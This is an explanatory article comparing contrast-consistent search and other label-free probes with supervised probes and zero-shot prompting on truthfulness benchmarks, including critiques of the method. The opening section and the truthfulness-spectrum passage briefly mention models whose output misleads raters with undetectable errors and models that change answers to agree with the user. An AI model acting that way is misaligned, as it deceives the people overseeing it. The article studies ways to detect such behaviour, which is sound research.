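# Unsupervised probes, supervised linear probes and zero-shot prompting compared on truthfulness tasks

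## The three methods and how they are scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers often want to use one to judge whether a statement is true or false, and there are three common ways to do this. They can ask the model and read the answer off its output probabilities. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally, using examples that people have labelled true or false. Or they can train the probe without labels, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The comparison of the three methods goes back to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022).

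One example question is "Are cats mammals?" In zero-shot prompting, a researcher feeds the question to the model and checks whether "Yes" or "No" is the more probable next token. To use a supervised probe, they feed in "Are cats mammals? Yes", record the model's internal state at the end of the text, and apply a formula fitted earlier to labelled statements. An unsupervised probe needs two runs, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and its formula is fitted to many such pairs without labels for the right answers.

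Researchers are interested in methods that need no labels because people may be unable to supply correct labels for what a very capable model can work out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a small present-day example. Five human annotators saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picked out the man's post about 60% of the time. A language model given the true labels, which came from the bloggers themselves, reached 80%. Training on the annotators' guesses would have lost much of that ability. Burns and colleagues add that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect, in which case its stated answers are also a poor guide.

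### Asking the model

In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains the question and no worked examples. Few-shot prompting adds some questions with answers before the question. The answer counts as "Yes" when the log-probability of "Yes", l₊, is greater than the log-probability of "No", l₋.

This rule can fail because many models favour one answer whatever the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this bias in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Calibrate Before Use*. GPT-3 favoured answers that were common in its training data and answers that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. With one prompt for judging whether a text was positive or negative, it gave "Positive" a high probability so often that the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. Its probabilities still separated the two classes well, and a cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

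Newer models have the same problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-no questions about words like "probably" and "might", with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. Most had a fixed preference for either "Yes" or "No". On questions without negation, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 99.7% of the time when the correct answer was "Yes" and 3% of the time when it was "No". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that five models leaned towards "no" in English, four of them even when "no" meant agreeing with the proposition.

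Calibration corrects for a model's bias toward one answer. Zhao and colleagues estimate this bias by replacing the real text with a contentless input such as "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. They then rescale the probabilities so that positive and negative are equally likely for that input. Burns and colleagues use a simpler variant, in which the answer is "Yes" when l₊ > l₋ + γ and the threshold γ is set so that exactly half the answers are "Yes". This raised zero-shot accuracy by about five points on average.

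Their variant uses no individual labels, but it assumes that half the correct answers are "Yes". That holds in their experiments because they balanced the datasets. If 90% of the correct answers were "Yes", predicting "Yes" only half the time would get at least 40% of the questions wrong.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model computes its output through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the text. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 8,192 entries.

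A linear probe turns one activation vector x into a number between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as x. The product w·x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If p is above 0.5, the probe classifies the statement as true. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it. The language model stays unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique to study what each layer of a neural network contributes.

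A supervised probe usually gets its w and b from logistic regression, which chooses the values that minimise the average penalty over a set of labelled statements. The penalty is −log p for a true statement (label 1) and −log(1 − p) for a false one (label 0), so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. During training, w shifts towards the activations of true statements that score too low and away from those of false statements that score too high. The labelled dataset can be large. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used 5,000 balanced examples to train the probes for each layer.

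In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) warn against reading the resulting p as a degree of belief. A value of 0.5 can mean that the model has no firm information about the statement, or merely that the probe is bad at separating statements of that sort.

Researchers also have to choose which vector x to use. Most experiments use the one at the last token because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can reflect the whole statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that the truth signal may no longer be present there. In "Boston is in the US.", for example, a last-token probe reads the activation at the full stop, although the words before it already determine whether the statement is true.

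A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. *DePass* (2025) trained one logistic-regression probe per layer on several Llama and Qwen models and found that accuracy rose with depth, often passing 90% in the middle-to-late layers. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer for simplicity, though their label-free probe did better on the middle layers for two of their six models. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used the layer where a label-free probe did best on a set of maths problems. Finding that layer requires knowing the right answers, so the "label-free" result depends on a little label information.

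### Contrast pairs and probes without labels

Label-free probes work on contrast pairs. A contrast pair is a question completed with each of two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One statement must be true and the other false, and nobody has to label which is which.

The halves also differ much more obviously in that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A method that just looks for a difference between them would probably find that one. Burns and colleagues remove this difference by subtracting the mean activation of all the "Yes" halves from each "Yes" half's activation, then doing the same for the "No" halves.

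A simplified model shows why this works. Suppose the activations for question i are

- cᵢ + e + sᵢt for the "Yes" half,
- cᵢ − e − sᵢt for the "No" half,

where cᵢ is the content of the question, e is the effect of the final word, and t is the effect of being true. The sign sᵢ is +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The raw difference between the halves is 2e + 2sᵢt, and a large e can drown out t. But e is the same in every pair, so subtracting the means cancels it. What remains is 2(sᵢ − s̄)t, where s̄ is the average of all the signs. With equally many "Yes" and "No" questions s̄ is zero, and the difference is just 2sᵢt. It points one way when the answer is "Yes" and the opposite way when it is "No".

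Without that balance, the subtraction also removes some of the truth signal. If the right answer to every question were "Yes", sᵢ − s̄ would always be zero. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues trained only on balanced data, so their method may depend on a fact about the labels after all. In real activations, any other property that separates the two halves and changes direction from question to question also survives the subtraction.

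Two label-free probes recur in the experiments. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) adjusts w and b until the two halves of each pair get confident and opposite probabilities. To answer a question with CCS, Burns and colleagues average p for the "Yes" half with 1 − p for the "No" half and check whether the result is above 0.5. The PCA probe, which they call CRC-TPC, uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences between halves vary most.

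### Accuracy, AUROC and the reference scores

Accuracy is the share of questions a method gets right. On balanced data, guessing gives 50%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the method tends to rank false items above true ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the cut-off does not affect it. This matters for zero-shot prompting because GPT-3 with the "Positive"-heavy prompt could score poorly on accuracy and very well on AUROC with the same outputs. A probe may therefore beat an uncalibrated prompt on accuracy because the prompt's cut-off is bad, and that lead would not appear in an AUROC comparison.

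Most experiments also report a supervised ceiling, the score of a method given the true labels. Burns and colleagues use logistic regression on the same kind of activations and test it on held-out questions. Canavan and colleagues add a few-shot prompt with correct answers. The term "ceiling" is a convention, because a supervised probe trained on too few examples can overfit and score below a label-free one.

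The random probe has random weights and no training. It is a better baseline than 50% because of how researchers score label-free probes.

### The sign of a label-free probe

Training on contrast pairs can separate true statements from false ones without establishing which group is which, an issue called sign ambiguity. Replacing w and b with −w and −b changes every probability p to 1 − p. The two halves of each pair still get opposite probabilities, with the same confidence as before, but every classification is reversed.

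Burns and colleagues sketch a way to settle the sign without labels. If statements A and B land in different groups, one of them must be false, so "A and B" must also be false. The group that "A and B" lands in is therefore the false one. This only works if the model handles "and" properly. In their evaluations, they simply scored both signs on the test set and kept the better accuracy. Canavan and colleagues likewise keep the direction with the higher AUROC.

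Using the test answers to choose the better of a probe's two signs takes only one bit of label information per test set, and a few labelled examples would usually be enough to identify the better sign of a good probe. The effect is larger for a bad probe. One that gets 30% of the questions right is reported as scoring 70%, and no probe can score below 50%. On 400 test questions, the size of most test sets in Burns and colleagues, even coin-flipping averages about 52% under this rule. Random probes can score far higher than that because their errors are not independent across questions, so a score of 65% or 70% means little without a random probe's score on the same data for comparison.

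### What counts as a truthfulness task

A truthfulness task here is any task with two possible answers, recast as judging whether a statement is true or false. The ten datasets of Burns and colleagues include sentiment (whether a film review is positive or negative), the topic of a news article, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, common sense and factual questions. Wen and colleagues add solutions to school maths problems and comparisons of two chatbot replies. They present each as a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False".

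The format allows only two answers, true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested common probes on statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and found that the probes often confidently classified them as true or false.

A high score on one task does not show that a probe has found truth in general. A probe trained on film reviews might respond only to whether the label matches the mood of the review. The evidence on how well truth probes work on other tasks is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on factual statements also worked on question answering, while *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks relied on almost entirely separate entries of the activation vector.

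Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and task-specific truth directions exist side by side. Their supervised probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on the kind of statement they were trained on, and transferred well between five kinds, from definitions to ethics. The same probes did little better than chance at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, so a general direction exists, but training on a single kind may not find it. One probe, trained on statements made under an instruction to play a dishonest person, scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. If its sign could have been flipped, as a label-free probe's can, the score would have been 0.72.

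## The first benchmark: six models and ten datasets

In 2022 Burns and colleagues tested CCS, zero-shot prompting and logistic regression on the same questions, using six language models and ten datasets. Averaged over five of the models, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, calibrated zero-shot prompting 67.2%, and logistic regression, which was trained on labels, 83.7%. How good 71.2% is depends on how well the prompts brought out the models' abilities and on what the supervised probe gained from its labels.

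### The CCS loss

CCS starts from a linear probe with random weights and adjusts them to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Let p⁺ be the probability of being true that the probe gives to the "Yes" half of a contrast pair, and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" half. The loss for that pair is the sum of two terms:

- consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

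The consistency term is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A useless probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 would meet this condition, but the confidence term, the square of the smaller probability, adds a penalty of 0.25. The confidence term would not be enough alone, because a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0 has no confidence penalty, though it has a consistency penalty of 1. With both terms, the lowest loss a probe can get while ignoring its input is 0.2, by always outputting 0.4. The loss is zero only when one statement in the pair gets 1 and the other gets 0.

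Suppose p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. To answer the question, CCS averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 to get 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". If we swap the two numbers, so that p⁺ = 0.2 and p⁻ = 0.9, the terms are (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 and 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is again 0.05. But the average is now 0.15, so the answer is "No". The sign of CCS is ambiguous because these opposite answers have the same loss.

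Burns and colleagues average the loss over all the contrast pairs in the training data. They train the probe ten times from different random weights, with 1,000 passes over the data each time, and keep the run with the lowest loss. This procedure requires no labels, but it does not make CCS reliable. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, reports that the performance of CCS can vary a lot between runs, datasets and models, and that getting a good probe may take many trials.

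A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the probe has found truth. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, a blog post responding to the paper, describes how information about the final word of each statement can remain after the means are subtracted. In a slightly adapted version of its example, one entry of the activation vector is +1 for the "Yes" half and −1 for the "No" half, with the signs swapped for one question in ten. The mean over the "Yes" halves is then 0.8. Subtracting it leaves +0.2 for most "Yes" halves and −1.8 for the rest, while the "No" halves end up at −0.2 or +1.8. The two halves of each pair still have opposite signs, so a probe with a large enough weight on this entry would have a loss near zero. It would answer "Yes" to 90% of the questions whatever they were about. When asked about this problem, Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work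 rather than find odd features like this one.

### Models, datasets and prompts

The six models are small and old by today's standards, and come in three kinds. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, writes text from left to right, as current chatbots do. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have an encoder, which turns the input into activations, and a decoder, which writes the output. UnifiedQA and T0 are versions of T5 trained further, UnifiedQA on question answering and T0 on many tasks written as prompts.

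RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoder-only models originally trained to fill in missing words. Prompting them for an answer is difficult, so Burns and colleagues first trained both on MNLI, a labelled dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then compared the probability that a proposed answer followed from the question with the probability that the answer contradicted the question. The "zero-shot" scores of these two models therefore depend on labelled training, although MNLI is not among the ten test datasets. They also ran CCS on the retrained models.

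The ten datasets come in five pairs, more or less:

- IMDB and Amazon ask whether a review is positive or negative.
- AG News and DBpedia ask for the topic of a text. They have more than two topics, so the researchers offered the right one and a randomly chosen wrong one.
- RTE asks whether one text implies another, and QNLI whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question.
- COPA asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and Story Cloze for the likelier ending of a story.
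- BoolQ consists of yes-no questions, and PIQA tests physical common sense.

The researchers drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, except COPA, which has only 500, with equal numbers of each label. They used 60% for training and 40% for testing. They tested each task with several prompt wordings, about nine on average, ranging from five for QNLI to thirteen for IMDB. They report the mean score over all wordings, so the zero-shot results reflect a typical prompt rather than the best one for each model. Most of the wordings came from the collection that T0's developers had written for their own model.

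For the encoder-decoder models, Burns and colleagues applied CCS to the last layer of either the encoder or the decoder, whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss. They used the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. Choosing the layer this way needs no labels, but choosing the sign of a CCS probe does, because the probe's answers are reversed if its accuracy is below 50%. Zero-shot answers were not corrected in this way, though GPT-J's uncalibrated accuracy averaged only 53.2% and so was presumably below 50% for some combinations of dataset and prompt.

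### The results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over datasets and prompts. The figures in brackets are standard deviations of accuracy across prompts for the same dataset. The mean in the last row leaves out T0.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CCS, all datasets together | PCA probe | Bimodal search | Logistic regression | CCS minus calibrated zero-shot |
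|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 (5.7) | 64.3 (6.2) | 62.1 (4.1) | 60.1 (3.7) | 65.7 (4.9) | 63.6 (5.5) | 79.8 (2.5) | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 (8.2) | 76.3 (6.0) | 78.5 (3.8) | 77.1 (4.1) | 77.0 (4.9) | 77.9 (4.9) | 86.1 (2.2) | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 (5.2) | 56.0 (5.2) | 61.7 (2.5) | 62.1 (2.3) | 60.8 (3.2) | 61.9 (2.3) | 78.1 (2.3) | +5.7 |
| T5 | 55.4 (5.7) | 58.8 (6.1) | 71.5 (3.0) | 72.7 (6.0) | 68.3 (4.6) | 67.4 (2.2) | 84.6 (3.1) | +12.7 |
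| UnifiedQA | 76.8 (9.6) | 80.4 (7.1) | 82.1 (2.7) | 84.8 (2.6) | 78.8 (3.0) | 80.0 (3.4) | 89.8 (1.9) | +1.7 |
| T0 | 87.9 (4.8) | 90.5 (2.7) | 77.6 (3.3) | 84.8 (3.7) | 65.3 (6.8) | 79.0 (5.1) | 90.5 (2.1) | −12.9 |
| Mean without T0 | 62.8 (6.9) | 67.2 (6.1) | 71.2 (3.2) | 71.5 (3.7) | 70.1 (4.1) | 70.2 (3.7) | 83.7 (2.4) | +4.0 |

CCS beats calibrated prompting by 4 points on average, but by just under 2 points if T5 is excluded. T5 did little better than guessing when prompted, so it had a lot of room for improvement. On UnifiedQA, which could already answer questions, CCS gained only 1.7 points.

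Burns and colleagues report a standard error of at most 0.8 points for their averages, so a 4-point lead is very unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. The choice of models adds more uncertainty. If we treat the five models as a random sample of language models, the average lead has a standard error of about 2.5 points, calculated from the five models' leads. It would then be hard to rule out that CCS has no advantage on a typical model.

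The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets (all except RTE), including some of the test examples, which inflates its prompting scores. With T0 included, calibrated zero-shot would average 71.1% and CCS 72.3%, shrinking CCS's lead to 1.2 points. Leaving T0 out is reasonable, but it removes the one model that had learned these tasks from similar prompts, and on that model zero-shot prompting beat CCS by 12.9 points. UnifiedQA's developers had trained it on BoolQ, but Burns and colleagues kept it in because they did not expect one dataset out of ten to make an important difference.

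CCS was also less sensitive to wording. Its accuracy varied between prompts by 3.2 points on average, about half as much as calibrated prompting's did. This may be partly because one CCS probe learned from all the wordings of a dataset at once, while a zero-shot answer depends on a single wording.

The other two label-free probes, PCA and bimodal search, each averaged about one point less than CCS. Bimodal search looks for a direction along which the differences between the two halves of each pair form two tight groups. It splits the differences at zero and minimises the sum of the two groups' variances relative to the total variance. On RoBERTa, the one model in the average where CCS did worse than calibrated prompting, the PCA probe did better than both. So the particular loss that defines CCS seems to matter less than one might expect. CCS also often did well with very few unlabelled pairs.

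GPT-J had the lowest score under logistic regression and under every form of prompting, and no label-free probe got above 62.1% on it. In a companion LessWrong post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns wrote that CCS still occasionally scored no better than chance and seemed to work less consistently on models that write from left to right. He added that the team did not understand the reasons well and had not tried hard to fix the problem. GPT-J was the only such model in the benchmark, so it is difficult to say whether the weakness was specific to GPT-J or common to models of that type.

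### How much of the distance to the supervised probe

CCS closes about 24% of the accuracy gap between calibrated zero-shot prompting and logistic regression [(71.2 − 67.2) / (83.7 − 67.2)]. If the starting point is uncalibrated zero-shot prompting, it closes about 40% [(71.2 − 62.8) / (83.7 − 62.8)].

A higher figure appears in the comments on the companion post, where one reader summarised the results as CCS covering "about half of the gap". Burns quoted the remark in his reply and did not dispute it. The figure is too high as an average, even measured from uncalibrated prompting, but it is about right for some models. From uncalibrated prompting, CCS covered 57% of the gap on DeBERTa and 55% on T5. From calibrated prompting, it covered 49% on T5, but only 26% on GPT-J, 22% on DeBERTa and 18% on UnifiedQA, and on RoBERTa it scored below calibrated prompting.

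Calibrated prompting is the fairer baseline for CCS. Calibration relies on half the correct answers being "Yes", and CCS benefits from the same balance when it subtracts the means. Comparing CCS with uncalibrated prompting would exaggerate the difference between the two methods.

Even the calibrated score may be too low. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* argues that language models are very sensitive to instructions, and suggests telling the model that it is an advanced AI that answers factual questions correctly. The post proposes adding the same text when training and testing CCS, since a better prompt might improve the activations too. Burns and colleagues averaged over many wordings of each question but did not compare instructions of this kind. The post also objects that 71% is too unreliable for any serious use.

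### Does CCS recover more than the model's output?

The commenter who spoke of "about half" was not surprised that a probe could compete with zero-shot prompting. The commenter reasoned that a model has to compute its answer somewhere, so some direction in its activations should closely match what it is about to output. Burns agreed that one should expect such directions, but he was surprised that one could find them without labels. Before the experiments, he had not been sure that a classifier could beat random guessing using unlabelled activations.

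If CCS only recovered the model's output, however, it would be of little use when that output was wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore tried to make the output worse without changing the question. They began each prompt with seven questions and absurd answers, such as that life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, or that telescopes work by beams coming out of the eye. A model that imitates its context should continue with more wrong answers, even if its activations still distinguish true from false.

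| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 | 86.1 → 86.3 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 78.1 → 79.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 84.6 → 86.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 89.8 → 90.1 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 | 90.5 → 90.3 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 → 65.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 83.7 → 84.3 |

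On UnifiedQA, the test went as the researchers had hoped: calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.5 points and CCS gained 1.7. But the prefix substantially lowered accuracy only on that model. GPT-J's prompting score rose by 3.2 points, and on DeBERTa CCS lost more than prompting did. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* concludes that the test provides little evidence about robustness, because the prefix failed to mislead five of the six models.

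It is unclear whether the prefix misled UnifiedQA, because Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The prefix may have reduced accuracy because it was unlike the text the model normally received. The researchers also looked at which words UnifiedQA assigned the highest probability when classifying IMDB reviews. "Positive" and "negative" ranked first without the prefix. Adding it made both less likely relative to other words, and many of the top candidates were then numbers, as were several answers in the prefix. The researchers see this as some evidence of imitation. If the model was imitating the prefix, it may have copied the form of the answers more than their falsehood, which would explain why correct answers reduced accuracy similarly.

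The result on UnifiedQA also depends on which activations the probe uses. The 83.8% comes from the encoder. When Burns and colleagues used the decoder, which produces the output, the prefix reduced CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%. This 7.5-point drop is close to the 9.5-point drop for prompting. They take this as a sign that activations further from the output are less tied to it. CCS can evidently find something other than the output, but a researcher who used only the decoder would have seen much less benefit.

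They made the output uninformative in a different way with a version of DeBERTa that had not been trained on MNLI. They put the proposed answer, "positive" or "negative", in a sentence before the Amazon review instead of at the end, and left no blanks for the model to fill. CCS on the last token's activations got 93.7% right, against 71.6% for a calibrated score computed from the output at the same token. This is good evidence that the activations at that position contained information the output there did not express well. It is weaker evidence that CCS beats asking the model, since the researchers had chosen a format in which the model's output should be of little use. The test also covers only one dataset, on which CCS scored about 94% in the ordinary setup too.

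### Is logistic regression a fair ceiling?

CCS is 12.5 points below the supervised ceiling on average. The commenter on the companion post argued that this gap would count as a negative result for CCS if the supervised probe only brought out each model's honest answers. But training on labels probably also fits the probe to the way a dataset defines its task, and CCS has no access to that information.

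AG News has separate categories for business and for science and technology, and a report on a chip maker's profits could go in either. The activations may represent everything relevant about the article without determining which category the makers of the dataset would pick, but a supervised probe can learn how they label such articles from other examples. For the same reason, accuracy is an imperfect measure of what CCS is supposed to find. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* points out that the researchers scored CCS against the correct labels, although its stated purpose is to discover what the model takes to be true. A probe that did this perfectly would lose accuracy wherever the two differ.

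Comparing T5 with its two descendants gives this objection some support. Calibrated prompting is 25.8 points below logistic regression on T5, 9.4 points below on UnifiedQA, and level with it on T0. Logistic regression's own accuracy changes much less, from 84.6% to 89.8% to 90.5%. Much of the supervised probe's lead may come from learning the conventions of each task, which T0 had already learned during its own training. But the extra training may instead have mainly helped the models output what their activations already contained, and these results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

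However, a lack of information about the task can hardly explain CCS's lower accuracy on T0. T0 answered correctly 90.5% of the time when prompted, so it had the knowledge and conventions that these tasks require. Logistic regression reached the same accuracy, so a linear probe could read the answers from the activations. CCS reached only 77.6%, probably because it found a worse direction than the one available. Training it on all ten datasets together raised its accuracy to 84.8%, which closed more than half of the gap.

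The ceiling may also be too low. The researchers gave logistic regression the activations of both halves of each pair, with separate weights for each. GPT-J's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so its probe had more than 8,000 weights to fit from the 600 training questions in a typical dataset. A probe with that many weights can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, and more labels might have raised its score. A linear probe on one layer also doesn't capture everything a model computes. The 83.7% is a useful reference point, but a method without labels could in principle exceed it, and prompting equalled it on T0.

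A supervised probe trained on a different dataset would make a cleaner comparison, because labels on product reviews contain no information about how a news dataset categorizes its stories. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon reviews alone, it averaged 71.8% in transfer, slightly more than when they trained it on each dataset separately. They suspect that the difference between right and wrong answers is especially clear in the activations for an easy task. They still subtracted the means separately for each dataset, so the probe had some help in transferring. They also tested transfer for logistic regression, but the 83.7% comes from probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

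*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* argues for a different baseline, random probes, whose accuracy turns out to be very high. It compares CCS with them to measure how well CCS singles out a good probe among all the possible ones. Prompting and logistic regression are interesting comparisons, it argues, but they measure something slightly different.

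## What explains the first result: random probes and principal components

Burns and colleagues built CCS around the logical property that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Much of its 71.2% accuracy in the first benchmark remained when other researchers repeated parts of the experiment without the training or with a different loss, although the original result had seemed to show that searching for this property works.

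### Untrained probes

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a 2023 blog post by Fabien Roger, covers two of the six original models, GPT-J and UnifiedQA. Roger kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so a good linear probe existed for each. One test used the random weights that CCS starts from, untrained. Roger scored each random probe using whichever of its two signs gave the higher accuracy, as is done for CCS probes. The random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

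A simple model shows how that can happen. Suppose the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair consists of a truth part, which points one way or the other depending on the right answer, and noise spread evenly over many directions. Let r² be the variance of the truth part divided by the total variance of the noise. A random direction picks up a little of both, and its average accuracy with the better sign is

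1/2 + arctan(r)/π

When r = 1, this is exactly 75%. Random probes would therefore score 75% if truth accounted for half of all the variation in the differences, and about 60% if it accounted for a tenth.

In the comments on the post, Burns replied that CCS still did much better, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He thought UnifiedQA's training on question answering had probably made truth stand out, and he remembered one narrow test in which random directions scored close to chance.

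Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, measured random probes more widely. They used 600 training and 400 test questions from each of IMDB, Amazon, BoolQ, AG News and RTE. They tested DeBERTa, a smaller UnifiedQA, and GPT-Neo, which generates text from left to right like GPT-J. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Activations | Random probes | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised probe |
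|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Mean | 63.9 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 86.7 |

On average, CCS scored 7.2 points above random probes, and the supervised probe scored 22.9 points above them. Training without labels gave a bit less than a third of the improvement that training with labels did. The results also varied widely between datasets. In 8 of the 20 combinations of activations and dataset, CCS did worse than the average random probe. On AG News with DeBERTa, CCS got 50% right, while random probes averaged 65.5% and the supervised probe got 94.3%.

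### Twenty directions at right angles

Roger also tested whether CCS finds one special direction, using a procedure called recursive CCS. After training a CCS probe, Roger trained a second constrained to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on up to twenty. For probes trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. On UnifiedQA it fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second.

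Burns had hoped that a model would represent only a few features resembling truth, so that a few bits of extra information would identify the right one. Roger argued that it would take at least 20 bits, because combinations of the twenty directions often work well too, which leaves a yes-or-no choice for each direction.

However, two probes can be at right angles and still give the same answers. In the comments, Roger gave the example of a model whose activations are (1, 1, …, 1) for every true statement and (−1, −1, …, −1) for every false one. Probes that each read a different entry are at right angles to one another, but they all separate the two groups perfectly and never disagree. Burns suspected that something similar was behind the result, because many different planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions. Settling this would require knowing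 how often the twenty probes disagree about individual questions, but the post gives only their accuracies.

In another test, Roger used labels to compute the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, and removed the component along this direction from every activation vector. The accuracy of CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Roger concluded that a single direction contains all the information about truth that a linear probe can use, and that CCS does not find it, since removing the CCS direction lowers accuracy by only about a point.

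Roger also took the result to mean that redundancy in the data does not explain the twenty good directions. Alex Mennen objected in the comments with an example in which every entry of a vector is a slightly noisy copy of one number. The data are highly redundant, because any single entry is enough to read the number, yet subtracting the average of the entries removes it. Another commenter got the same collapse from artificial data with two separately informative dimensions, and suggested that the result may have more to do with linear algebra than with language models. Removing the component along the difference of the means makes the two means equal. Any weighted sum of the entries then has the same average over true statements as over false ones, which leaves a linear probe little information for telling them apart. Roger agreed that the effect was not specific to neural networks, but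 said it can fail to appear when a few outliers distort the means.

The test matters to someone who wants to delete information about truth from a model's activations. Burns agreed that CCS is unsuitable for this and thought supervised probes probably are too. The test has little bearing on which method answers more questions correctly.

### High accuracy with a high loss

If CCS works because it finds consistent probabilities, its loss should be low on new questions. The natural threshold is the loss of a probe that gives every statement the same probability p:

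L(p) = (2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1

The derivative, 10p − 4, is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.2. Roger found that the loss of trained CCS probes on test questions was sometimes above 0.2. The probes had overfitted their training data and often assigned probabilities near 1 to both halves of a pair, or near 0 to both. Burns confirmed that a histogram in the original paper, which shows probabilities neatly separated into two groups, came from the training questions.

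Accuracy can stay high because CCS does not need consistent probabilities to answer correctly. It answers "Yes" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5, that is, when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. If p⁺ = 0.99 and p⁻ = 0.90, the loss is 0.89² + 0.90² ≈ 1.6, eight times that of the constant guess, but CCS still answers "Yes".

Fry and colleagues point out that because the sigmoid function always increases, p⁺ is greater than p⁻ exactly when w·(x⁺ − x⁻) is greater than zero. The constant b cancels, so the answer depends only on the difference between the two activation vectors. They recommend against treating CCS outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, the probe on UnifiedQA's encoder was far more confident than the probe on its decoder, but its accuracy was only 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

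Burns replied to Roger that he cared more about accuracy than loss, and that the difference between training and test data was not essential. An unsupervised method can train on the questions it is supposed to answer. This is a reasonable defence of the method's accuracy, but a low loss on those questions is poor evidence that a probe has found truth.

### Variance instead of consistency

The PCA probe and bimodal search don't produce probabilities that could be made consistent, yet they averaged 70.1% and 70.2% in the benchmark of Burns and colleagues. (These figures come from the March 2024 version of the paper and agree with its scores for individual models. Discussions from 2023 quote 69.2% and 69.8%.) Both methods scored about three points above calibrated prompting, so label-free probes keep about three quarters of their lead over prompting without the CCS loss.

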